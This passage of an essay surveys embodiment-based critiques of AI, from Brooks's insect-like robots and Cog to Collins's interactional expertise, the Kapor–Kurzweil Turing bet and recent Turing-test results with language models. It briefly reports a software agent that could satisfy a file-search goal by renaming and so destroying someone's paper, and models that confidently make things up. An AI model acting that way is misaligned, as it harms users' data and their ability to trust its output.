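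Suppose Allen is heading north toward the far end of a room, and a chair stands ahead of it, 30 degrees to the left. To use made-up numbers, let the goal pull with a strength of 1 and the chair push with a strength of 1 divided by the square of its distance in meters. At 3 meters the push is 1/9, and the robot follows the sum of the pull and the push, about 4 degrees to the right of north. If the chair stays at the same angle, the robot steers 9 degrees to the right at 2 meters and 75 degrees at 1 meter, where the push is as strong as the pull. The push fades as the robot gets past the chair. The top layer, which has been measuring how the wheels turn, detects that the robot has drifted east and sends a corrected heading.

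The program did not identify a chair or plan a path around it. If somebody pulls the chair back while the robot is passing, the next echoes change and so does the steering. One weakness is that, in this simple version, a chair exactly in the robot's path would cancel the pull at 1 meter, and the robot would stop there until something disturbed the balance.

### From soda cans to carpets

Brooks's group built several of these robots. Tom and Jerry were toy cars that chased moving objects without hitting them, and their entire program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Herbert, a much more ambitious project, wandered through the laboratory's offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks.

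Herbert's parts cooperated without sending each other messages. A laser scanner found a can and steered the robot until the can was in front of its arm. The arm's program monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. To get home, the robot followed one set of turning rules when its hand was open and another when its hand was closed around something.

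Brooks reported that Herbert found cans reliably in tens of trials and picked them up more than a hundred times. It did the whole job, from search to return, in one final demonstration. Its chips tended to work loose within a quarter of an hour. Brooks noted that Herbert seemed to be planning routes and building maps, although it did neither. He took this as proof that a simple mechanism can produce a lot of apparently purposeful behavior. But it is also a reason to be cautious about using such behavior to judge how close the robots had come to thought.

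Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing a kilogram, walked over rough ground and followed warm bodies. Different parts of its network controlled different motors, and no part held a model of the whole robot or even of a whole leg. Another robot, Toto, was a counterexample to the complaint that such machines could not use maps. When it recognized a landmark such as a corridor, a free unit in its network came to represent that place and linked to the units for neighboring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread along these links from the destination's unit to the unit for the robot's current position, where it indicated which direction to take. Brooks therefore objected to a central description that a separate program consults and manipulates, not to maps as such.

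The approach reached the public through iRobot, a company that Brooks founded in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis. In 2002 iRobot began selling the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. The early models had no map of the house. They drove in spirals, followed walls, turned away from whatever they bumped into and backed off from stairs, and they cleaned most of a floor in about half an hour. Millions of people bought one, more than bought any robot descended from Shakey. However, an internal model proved worth having even for vacuuming once it was cheap enough. In 2015 iRobot brought out a Roomba with a camera and a map, which could clean in straight rows and return to the places it had missed.

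### Cog

In 1992 Brooks's group moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid and started work on Cog, which had no legs. Brooks and Stein (1994), in *Building Brains for Bodies*, planned to give it vision, hearing, skillful hands and the beginnings of language. It would learn to "think" by using its bodily experience to master increasingly abstract tasks. They drew on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who held that people understand abstract matters through physical ones, as when they "confront" a fact. If abstract thought works this way, a humanlike body would give a robot the right kind of experience to build on. Brooks and Stein admitted that they could only make a small start, and expected to learn more from the attempt than from the finished robot.

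Cog did learn some things. *The cog project* (1999), the group's own account, describes a torso with 21 independent joint movements, senses of sight, hearing, touch and balance, and several routines that linked its vision to its movements. One of the researchers told MIT News that when they gave Cog a new head with completely different mechanics, they ran the same software again and Cog relearned the quick eye movements that center an object in view. This was a nice demonstration of learning through a body, but a long way from abstract thought.

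Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that Cog had failed to achieve any of its goals and was already in a museum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked on the project, told him that it had been making progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students. Dreyfus answered that students would not have left a project that was making progress. This is not very convincing, since students leave projects for many reasons. His better point was that Dennett assumed human intelligence lies further along the same continuum as insect intelligence. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had named this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a flight to the moon.

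Brooks was more candid than Dennett. In a passage Dreyfus quotes, Brooks wondered whether a fundamental change in thinking was needed, and wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it".

### Would the layers ever add up to thought?

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh had raised the problem of scale much earlier, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), a reply to a draft of Brooks's first essay. He granted that a surprising amount of skilled activity needs no reasoning. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can often let the pieces and the gaps determine the next move, because everything that matters is on the table. Kirsh thought that much of human life is different. People take advice, remember similar cases, leave themselves reminders and imagine what would happen if they did something else.

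These activities require *concepts*, by which Kirsh meant the ability to pick out what different objects have in common and combine it freely with other ideas. A person with the concept "red" can think of a red apple and red paint, and can wonder whether to paint the door red. A controller like Allen's has signals that vary with its surroundings, but it cannot use a signal outside its place in the circuit to think about a door that isn't there. Brooks held that such thinking is slow and accounts for little of what people do. Kirsh replied that it is common and that it can be fast, since speakers choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds.

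When people listed things his robots could not do, Brooks replied that it is unfair to claim that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. That argument justifies studying simpler kinds of intelligence, but Brooks also thought his approach could be extended to "cover the whole story" of intelligence, human intelligence included. He denied that he was exaggerating to pull people toward a sensible middle position, as some colleagues supposed. Yet he conceded that nobody could say whether his approach would scale up, and he listed getting more than about a dozen behaviors to cooperate among the problems still to solve. His "feeling" was that thought and consciousness would emerge as robots coped with more complicated worlds, but he didn't describe how.

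Dreyfus's deeper objection was that Brooks had finessed the frame problem rather than solved it, because his robots operate in a world where somebody has already fixed what can be relevant. Allen's designer had decided beforehand that distances matter and how strongly the robot should react to them, so Allen steers around a chair in the same way whether the chair is blocking a fire exit or meant for a tired visitor. People, by contrast, learn what matters. Someone who has lived in a city for years sees its streets differently from a newcomer, because they have learned to notice more from each wrong turn, and what they notice changes what they do next.

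Dreyfus was a little unfair to write that Brooks left learning to future research. By 1991 a six-legged robot built by Brooks's group had learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, using a switch on its belly to signal failure. But the programmers had supplied the separate leg movements, and the robot learned only when to use them. Brooks also reported that an attempt to produce new behaviors by simulated evolution had failed. Dreyfus was therefore right on the main point. The designers of these robots stopped the regress that had troubled rule writers by choosing the sensors and reflexes themselves.

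The philosopher Vincent Müller was more hopeful. In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) argued that Brooks's robots have about as much representation as traditional AI and differ from it in having no central control. He found the approach promising for intelligent agents but not for conscious ones, and therefore not for humanlike AI.

### Is an environment enough?

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real surroundings, but didn't think the surroundings had to be physical. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that an operating system or a database would work as well as a physical environment and cost less.

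Brooks's own distinction between being *situated* and being *embodied* allows for the kind of system Etzioni in effect wanted, one that is situated but has no body. An airline reservation system is situated, because its answers change as seats sell, but it has no body. A factory robot that sprays paint in a fixed pattern has a body but is not situated, because it doesn't perceive the object it is painting.

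His group built a "softbot", or software robot, for the Unix operating system and named it Rodney. It used commands that list files as its senses and commands that move or compress files as its hands, as described in *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994). It could carry out an order to compress, at midnight, every file over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week. Rodney worked in a real environment, where people were constantly logging in and renaming things. No program could know every file on every machine it could reach, so Rodney had to gather information while it was still planning.

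Some of the difficulties would be familiar to a roboticist. A planner told to find the file called "core-dump" might satisfy the request by renaming somebody's paper "core-dump", and the paper would be lost if the next step was to delete that file. The group therefore had to distinguish finding out that something is true from making it true.

Rodney was traditional symbolic AI, with hand-written descriptions of more than forty commands, and like Herbert it did not lead to general intelligence. But Etzioni was right about the environment. Today's software agents, mostly language models that issue commands and read the results, work in that kind of environment and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

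### What Brooks conceded in 2025

In September 2025 Brooks wrote in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that language models had become good at language and at answering general questions without any direct experience of the world and with none of the grounding "that everyone had expected". He counted himself among the researchers astonished by this. He still complained that the models make things up with great confidence, but accepted that they undeniably worked much better than anything before them.

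Not everyone thought AI needed robots. Etzioni, for one, had denied it. But the idea was an old one. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that building a mechanical person, with cameras for eyes and wheels to move on, was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine. He thought it impractical, as Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, and suggested that a brain without a body could try games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Turing doubted only the learning of languages, because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion, but language models have since learned languages without either.

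The claim that engineers had to start with robots was clearly wrong for conversation and reasoning. Researchers who trained machines on text achieved both first, without waiting for anyone to solve perception or walking. People with bodies wrote that text, but this does not make the claim right, because it was advice to engineers about what to build.

Brooks still holds part of this position. He argues that people still decide what goes into a learning system and what comes out, and that in speech recognition, for example, engineers first process the sound in ways that reflect human hearing. That may be right, but it gives the body a much smaller role than the physical grounding hypothesis did. In the same essay he argues that robots will not become dexterous by watching videos, because hands depend on touch. The success of language models does not settle that claim, because it is about a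 physical ability.

The evolution argument was half right. Sensing and moving did prove harder for machines than conversation, much as Brooks and Moravec thought, but engineers were able to get machines to converse first.

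## Can language alone teach what bodies know?

Around 1990 Lenat and Dreyfus disagreed about how much a mind can learn without much use of a body, a question close to Turing's doubt about languages. Their example was a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had written about, under the name Madeleine, in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She was sixty when he met her, had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. Her family had always done everything for her, so she had never used her hands, which she described as lumps of dough. She could not read Braille and knew books only from people reading to her. Even so, Sacks found her well informed and a fluent, lively talker.

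Lenat cited Madeleine as evidence that common sense needs very little bodily experience. Dreyfus replied in his 1992 book that she was nothing like a computer, because she had physical and emotional feelings and a body that had an inside and an outside and could be moved around by other people. On this view, when someone read to her about a character who was cold or humiliated, she could draw on having been cold and humiliated herself.

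Madeleine's case is weaker evidence than Lenat needed. Sacks found that she had normal feeling in her hands but had never used them. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach, and one day she lost patience and grabbed a bagel. Within a year she was modeling heads in clay. Sacks was interested in her hands and did not check whether she talked about seeing and handling things as other people do. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, admit that he is not a reliable source for the use they made of her case, because his purpose was different.

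### The lion and the chair

In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus's book, Collins (1996) sided with Lenat about Madeleine and with Dreyfus about computers. His argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Dreyfus had similarly argued that lions would have no word that means what "chair" means to people, because their knees don't bend the way human knees do.

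Collins thought this was true of a society of lions but not of every individual lion. If people brought up a lion cub that was capable of conversation, it would learn to talk about chairs as they do, despite its legs, because the people around it sit down. The usual shape of people's bodies affects their language, but one person can learn the language from the others without having that shape. Madeleine had done this. Collins thought computers could not, because nobody knew how to bring one up in a society, and that giving one arms and legs would not help.

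In the mid-1990s Collins began spending long periods with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. By the end of the decade he was joining in their technical arguments, although he could not do the mathematics or run the equipment. He called this *interactional expertise*, meaning fluency in the language of a specialty without the ability to do the work.

An exchange in 2000 gives an idea of the level at which Collins could discuss the physics, because he found a real gap in an argument made by Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometers long. Barish told him that a 40-meter prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, so the hundredfold increase in length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, in which mirrors send light back into the instrument to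 strengthen the beam. It had not, although the big detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether power recycling could add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it could, but thought this noise would be tedious to remove and not a fundamental problem.

Collins and Evans generalized such experiences into the *strong interactional hypothesis*, which holds that someone who has only talked with the practitioners of a skill can, in principle, become so fluent that no test based on language alone will distinguish them from a practitioner. The hypothesis doesn't imply that anyone can learn to ride a bicycle by talking about it. Collins and Evans also suspect that the language of a skill would decay if nobody in a society practiced the skill. They call the hypothesis a bold conjecture that may be wrong. If it is right, the necessity claim fails for conversation, at least as a claim about what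 each speaker must have experienced.

### Three reasons why people can't say what they know

Polanyi treated all tacit knowledge as having much the same source. Collins divided it by what keeps people from stating it, and reached a different conclusion about machines for each kind.

*Relational tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people could state but haven't, perhaps because it is secret or because nobody has noticed that it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of gas laser, in which a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, had to be connected to the top electrode. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept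 the connecting lead short and its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) low. According to Collins and Thorne's *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), a scientist could copy the arrangement without understanding why it worked, and people explained it in terms of inductance only later. Once someone has written this kind of knowledge down, a machine can have it too, but as long as people keep inventing things, there will always be more that nobody has written down yet.

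*Somatic tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people can't follow as instructions because of the limits of their bodies and brains. Balancing on a bicycle is the usual example. Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, pointed out that on an asteroid with very weak gravity, a bicycle would fall so slowly that a rider could balance by consulting written rules, as people do when they assemble flat-pack furniture. Engineers have also built machines that balance on a bicycle with gyroscopes and feedback. Collins concluded that this kind of tacit knowledge is no obstacle to machines. This conflicts directly with Dreyfus's emphasis on the body, and Collins seems to be right, at least about balancing.

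*Collective tacit knowledge* belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. A cyclist in traffic has to know what drivers will tolerate and what a glance or a hesitation means, and both differ between China and America. Collins says he can greet his beloved after a long absence with "you bastard" and expect her to take it as affection, but the same greeting would offend almost anyone else. A machine that only repeats the movements or the words will make mistakes, because the right behavior depends on the circumstances and on customs that keep changing.

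In 2008 Collins thought that no foreseeable machine could cope with collective tacit knowledge, and his main example was cycling in traffic. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several cities, so a machine can evidently handle some traffic customs without growing up in a society. Collins could reply that engineers have to adapt the cars for each new place, whereas an immigrant adapts without their help.

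### How much body does a speaker need?

The philosopher Evan Selinger thought that Collins had changed the subject, because everyone in Collins's examples could already speak. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), a four-part exchange with Dreyfus and Collins, Selinger argued that the body matters most when a person first acquires a language, and he challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language.

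Collins admitted that his evidence did less than he had thought to show that the body is irrelevant. He also accepted Selinger's claims about learning, but answered that they required only a vestigial body. He preferred to ask how the ability to join a society declines, if it does, as a speaker has less of a body, which is a question researchers could investigate.

Dreyfus thought both men had a point, but held that full understanding requires bodily engagement. Elsewhere he said that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk to each other still doesn't understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins replied that one could talk fluently about the value and purpose of all those cuts without being able to recognize them. The two were partly arguing about the word "understand", but whether being able to recognize the cuts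 ever changes what a surgeon says is a factual question. If it does, a clever judge could ask about it and identify the fluent outsider.

Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, added that Dreyfus had never rejected every possible form of AI. That is fair to Dreyfus's careful statements, though he often wrote as if he did reject them all. Collins (2008) replied in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, where he stated his own position in testable form. He held that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test unless somebody found a way of embedding it in "lived social life", and that the machine would probably need only a minimal body.

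Collins conceded somewhat more in 2020. He now thought he had agreed with Lenat too hastily, because Madeleine had a human brain and a computer doesn't start with one. Human brains evolved together with human bodies and speech, whereas cats and dogs grow up in human homes, hear people talk all day and never learn to speak. He still saw no reason why an artificial brain of the right kind would need a body that could do what other people do, but he left open whether anyone could build such a brain.

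### Can listeners tell the difference?

Collins and Evans tested their hypothesis on people with the imitation game, the parlor game on which Turing modeled his test. A judge puts open-ended questions to two people, one who has the ability in question and one who has only learned to talk about it, and tries to tell which is which. Collins described this design in an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008).

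In the best-known experiment, color-blind people pretended to have normal color vision. Collins expected them to pass because they have spent their lives among people who talk about ripe strawberries and traffic lights, and the judges could not tell them from people who see color normally. He expected people without perfect pitch to fail when they pretended to have it. Perfect pitch is the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, and most people who lack it have never spent much time among people who discuss what it is like. Judges with perfect pitch did find the pretenders out, which suggests that the color-blind people did not pass only because judges in general are bad at the game.

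The color-blind result is still weaker evidence than it seems. The experiments were small, and most color-blind people confuse only some colors, so they have some color experience to draw on.

People who have been blind since early childhood are a much harder case for the hypothesis. Collins and Evans doubted it when they began these games in 2007, and were looking for where it failed. To their surprise, blind people also did well at passing for sighted, but when sighted people pretended to be blind, blind judges caught most of them. One would expect this if the skill comes from listening, since blind people hear sighted people talk all the time and few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

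Collins also took the test himself, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. Nine physicists compared his written answers with a real colleague's. Seven could not decide which was the real physicist, and two picked Collins. But the rules helped him by excluding mathematical questions and personal ones (such as who had supervised his doctorate), and the organizers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result shows that he could discuss the ideas of the field in words, which is all he claimed. A judge who was free to ask for a calculation would have exposed him quickly.

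### What blind people know about color

In the seventeenth century, John Locke wrote about a blind man who said he finally understood scarlet and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant the story to show that words cannot replace a missing sense. Psychologists have since asked blind people about color more systematically, and most of their findings would have surprised him.

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes an experiment by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in color than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar inferences about objects the experimenters invented.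 So the blind participants had missed some individual facts about color but understood how color works, including why some kinds of objects have a standard color and others vary.

This pattern would be odd if people learned about color by memorizing what others tell them, since "bananas are yellow" is about the easiest color fact to put into a sentence. An earlier study by the same group, on the appearance of animals, similarly found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about color, although color is easier to state than shape. Sighted people may seldom mention the color of something everyone can see. Blind people seem to work out a good deal from general knowledge, such as the fact that animals of one kind tend to look alike.

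Very young children can do some of this. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl named Kelli. When her mother told her to look up, Kelli raised her hands and kept her head still. She took "look" to mean exploring by touch when it applied to her, but she understood that other people could see things from a distance. She also learned that physical objects have colors and that ideas do not.

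These results considerably weaken the view that people can understand a quality only through the sense that detects it. They weaken Selinger's argument much less, because everyone in the studies could hear and touch and had a human brain. Kelli could explore objects with her hands, whereas a language model trained only on text has no senses. Comparing such models with people is therefore a more severe test than any Collins could run on human beings.

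### What Collins expected of machines

Collins thought a good Turing test could be very short. In *The New Orthodoxy* he proposed asking the machine to edit a few well-chosen passages. One of them said his spell-checker would correct "weerd processor" but not "world processor". A human editor would leave both mistakes alone, because the sentence is about them. He argued that a machine could do the same only if it was fluent in the language and followed the argument, which would require it to be part of a society. Current language models edit such passages without difficulty.

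Collins held to his general position as neural networks improved. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) reviews a book in which he denied that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was close to human-level AI. Collins told his interviewer Richards that human intelligence is essentially collective, so builders are wrong to try to reproduce a single brain.

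Collins's tone changed somewhat after ChatGPT. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he called the gains in handling language startling and accepted that models might keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. He complained that they had no moral compass, since they make things up as fluently as they report facts. By 2026, Collins and Thorne described the success of language models as, among other things, a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, reasoning that networks trained on what people write come much closer to taking part in a society than earlier programs did.

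They have a point, because the models improved by absorbing what whole societies had written, not by acquiring bodies. But in 2008 Collins had said that nobody had any idea how to embed a machine in social life, and training on a vast amount of text is not obviously what he meant. He could now say that reading counts as a kind of social immersion, but then the requirement was much easier to meet than he thought. If reading doesn't count, the models became fluent without being immersed in social life.

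According to Collins and Thorne, the models still lack the talk that goes on inside closed groups of experts. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper from the fringe of their field and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the style was wrong, and the paper reminded them of other cranky attacks on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgments largely by talking to each other, and little of that talk reaches print. In a related experiment, Collins, Grote and colleagues customized models to give priority to selected fringe papers and found them easy to sway (*Large language models eroding science understanding*, 2026). That is a practical worry but a less convincing sign of poor judgment, since the experimenters had told the models what to favor.

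Collins and Thorne's main experiment used the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show host hides a car in one box and goats in two others. A contestant picks a box, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three. In April 2025 they gave 20 language models a version in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. All ten people they asked considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which is a reason to stay with the first box.

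This was a failure of common sense, but the models' lack of bodies hardly explains it, since plenty of text says that goats give milk and cars need gasoline. However, the comparison favored the people. The experimenters had just explained the standard puzzle and its solution to them, which encourages people to look for what is different in the new version. The experimenters had also discarded four of the original 14 replies, one of which was a bare "yes", the same answer the models gave.

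Collins and Thorne expected models to get the puzzle right within a year or two, once people had written about it, and said this would show a change in the available text, not in the models' ability to reason. They had seen a similar change before, when ChatGPT in 2023 recommended switching even if the boxes had glass doors, but later versions accounted for the glass. Collins then tried his own variation, in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit they do not know how. It is very unlikely that anyone had published the answer to that variation. Their stronger claim, that models fail whenever a question is new to the written record, has been contradicted by AI systems that have since solved open mathematical problems.

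Dreyfus's and Collins's views imply different weaknesses in a model trained on text. If Dreyfus is right, the model should do worst where a person would answer by imagining being there, as when judging whether a tired child will manage a steep flight of stairs, and more text about stairs should not help much. If Collins is right, stairs should pose no particular trouble, because people have written about them at length. The model should instead have trouble with whatever people know but have not yet written down, such as a laboratory's unpublished tricks or the name of a researcher whose results colleagues have quietly stopped believing. A model that was reliable about stairs but very poor on laboratory gossip would fit Collins's view much better than Dreyfus's. But a human outsider who had read only the published papers would not know the gossip either, so a fair comparison requires a model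 that has had access to the researchers' conversations.

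## What did the objections predict, and who is winning the bet?

Around the turn of the century, two of the critics aimed their objections at specific forecasts. In *On the Internet* (2001), Dreyfus challenged the Extropians, a movement of technology enthusiasts that began in California in the late 1980s. According to Stoner's *In Defense of Hyperlinks* (2004), the Extropians hoped that digitized people would live forever in cyberspace with instant access to all the world's knowledge. Dreyfus answered that people without bodies could no longer tell what was relevant, and so could not find most of the information they needed. In 2002, Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

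### Search engines as a warning

Dreyfus used search engines as evidence. People depend on them because nobody organizes the web the way librarians organize a library. The search engines of the time mostly matched words, and Dreyfus thought they lacked the common sense to judge relevance because they had no bodies. To illustrate this, he reused his example of a jockey with allergies, this time on a track covered in hay.

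*Knowledge abundance* (Weinberger, 2002) repeats Dreyfus's estimate that perhaps 30 percent of the pages a search engine listed were relevant, and that it found only a small share of the relevant pages that existed. If 100 pages on the web would answer a question, an engine that listed 100 pages, 30 of them relevant, would be doing quite well. The user would be pleased with the 30 and never learn about the other 70. Don Swanson, a pioneer of information retrieval, called this the "fallacy of abundance".

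That is a problem for a lawyer who needs every precedent, but much less of one for someone who wants a recipe. Weinberger, who found Dreyfus's general case against AI convincing, replied, roughly, that most people need only a good enough answer and can search again if they don't get one. Levy called the chapter on search the book's weakest in his review, also titled *On the Internet*. He pointed out that users can supply the missing common sense themselves by choosing words likely to appear in the pages they want.

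Stoner had the most interesting answer. He accepted that a search engine would never understand a page, but noticed that the people who write web pages do understand them and record their judgments in links. Google already treated each link to a page as a vote for its quality. Stoner proposed using links to judge relevance as well, by looking for groups of pages that link to one another. Suppose a fan writes a guide to Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, and never mentions the show. Other fans will link to the guide, so an engine could offer it to someone who searches for "Star Trek alien language resources". A page by someone who hates *Star Trek* fan sites may contain all the right words, but its author won't link to those sites, so the engine could rank it lower.

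Stoner was right that a program can do a lot by borrowing human judgments. Google became the usual way to find things on the web, and search engines also learned from which results people clicked. But he was too optimistic about spam. He expected link groups to give search engines an insurmountable advantage, because no legitimate site would link to a spam page. Spammers responded by buying links from legitimate sites and planting them in the comments on ordinary blogs.

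Search engines also later got better at interpreting queries. In 2019 Google began using a language model called BERT for this. One of its example queries asked whether a traveler from Brazil to the USA needs a visa. The older system had not given enough weight to the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, while the new one got the direction right. So Dreyfus's forecast that search would hardly improve was wrong, and the improvement did not require a body. The second edition of his book added a chapter on Second Life, an online world where people act through animated figures, and its publisher describes the rest as revised throughout.

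Search engines were weak evidence against the Extropians. A digitized person would be a copy of somebody who had spent decades in a body, and would presumably start with that person's sense of what matters, whereas a search engine never had such a sense. Dreyfus still needed to show that this sense fades once the body is gone, and that a simulated body could not preserve it.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

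The bet was the first that the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, agreed to administer. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and it goes to a charity the winner chooses.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor argues that a machine without human experiences would give itself away. He had in mind people's bodies, but also their surroundings, their self-awareness and the emotions that limit what they can think. His second argument is that tacit knowledge "will not be found in books", so scanning a library might produce an "idiot savant", an old term for someone with one extraordinary ability and severe limitations elsewhere, which a judge would easily recognize. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both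 came down to recalling facts. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

The argument about learning is incomplete because everyday knowledge can affect what people write even if nobody has ever written it down. A novelist doesn't explain that a person carrying two suitcases can't easily open a door, but has the character put one down first. Whether a machine can recover such knowledge from enough text is an empirical question, but Kapor treated it as settled.

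In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) agreed that most experience is not book learning and called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people and by observing vast amounts of human interaction over the web. He also agreed that emotion is at least as basic as thought, and planned to make emotional intelligence the main target of his effort to reverse-engineer the brain. When Kapor objected that hormones influence emotion in ways scientists barely understood, Kurzweil replied that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information.

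The two men therefore disagreed less about what a machine would need than about whether engineers could supply it by 2029. Machines have since become fluent mainly by training on text, without bodies and without anyone having reverse-engineered the brain. Neither man expected this, so if Kurzweil wins, it will be partly for a reason he didn't give.

Kurzweil saw one difficulty more clearly than Kapor did. A machine that pretends to be a person has to invent a life story and defend it, which is harder than remembering a real one. Kurzweil concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass a valid test, and said this was his bet.

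The table lists predictions from both sides that evidence could prove wrong.

| Who | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Search engines will stay poor at judging relevance, because they lack common sense | Engines that usually list a relevant page first |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | A network that learns humanlike associations from its own experience must have human needs and emotions and a humanlike body | A network without these that learns from its own experience and generalizes sensibly across everyday situations |
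| Brooks | Language and reasoning are fairly simple once a machine can sense and move well | Good robots that remain very hard to teach to speak and reason |
| Collins | No machine will pass a well-designed Turing test without being embedded in social life | A pass by a machine that has only read what people wrote, unless reading counts as social life |
| Kapor | A machine taught by reading will fail when a judge asks about physical, perceptual and emotional life | Determined judges who ask about these things and still can't identify the machine |
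| Kapor | No machine will pass the bet's test by the end of 2029 | A pass in an official session |
| Stoner | Search engines can use links to judge relevance without understanding pages | Links that improve search very little, or spam that makes them useless |
| Kurzweil | A machine will pass the bet's test by the end of 2029 | No pass by then |
| Kurzweil | Machines will get the experience they need from real or virtual bodies and from contact with people | Bodies and human contact that do little to improve machines on questions about human experience |

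These predictions also mattered to people who worried about superhuman machines. Vinge had warned that the human era would end soon after such machines arrived. If the necessity claim is true, bodiless machines will never get that far, and Vinge's worry is less urgent. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that superhuman AI was likely within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom thought a body would be easy to provide. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could give an artificial brain a steady stream of information, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let it act. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a machine needs senses, but it does not answer Collins, who thought a machine needs a place in human society, or Kapor's point about emotion.

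Kapor could also have been right about the Turing test without that reassuring Vinge much. A machine might be so unconvincing about grief or toothache that any judge could identify it within a minute, and still be better than people at engineering or military planning.

### Early claims of success

For years, people had claimed that programs had passed the Turing test or come close. From the early 1990s, the businessman Hugh Loebner paid for an annual contest in which judges chatted with people and programs. Biever (2023) reports in *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* that the contest ended after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out.

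The best-known claim that a program had passed the Turing test came from the University of Reading in 2014. According to Knibbs, in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, the organizers required a program to fool judges more than 30 percent of the time in five-minute conversations. The winner, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and gaps in knowledge. Kurzweil would have gained from accepting the result, but he tried the program, found it poor and published the transcript. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

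### Five minutes with a stranger

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a much better test. They released their results in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, knowing that one was a machine, and then had to choose the human. Judges who could only guess would choose the machine half the time. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the participants were 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

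The researchers instructed some of the models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

| Machine | Instructions | Length | Judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
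| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 minutes | 17% |

ELIZA mostly turns the user's own statements into questions. About three judges in four identified it in five minutes, which shows that they were paying attention rather than choosing at random.

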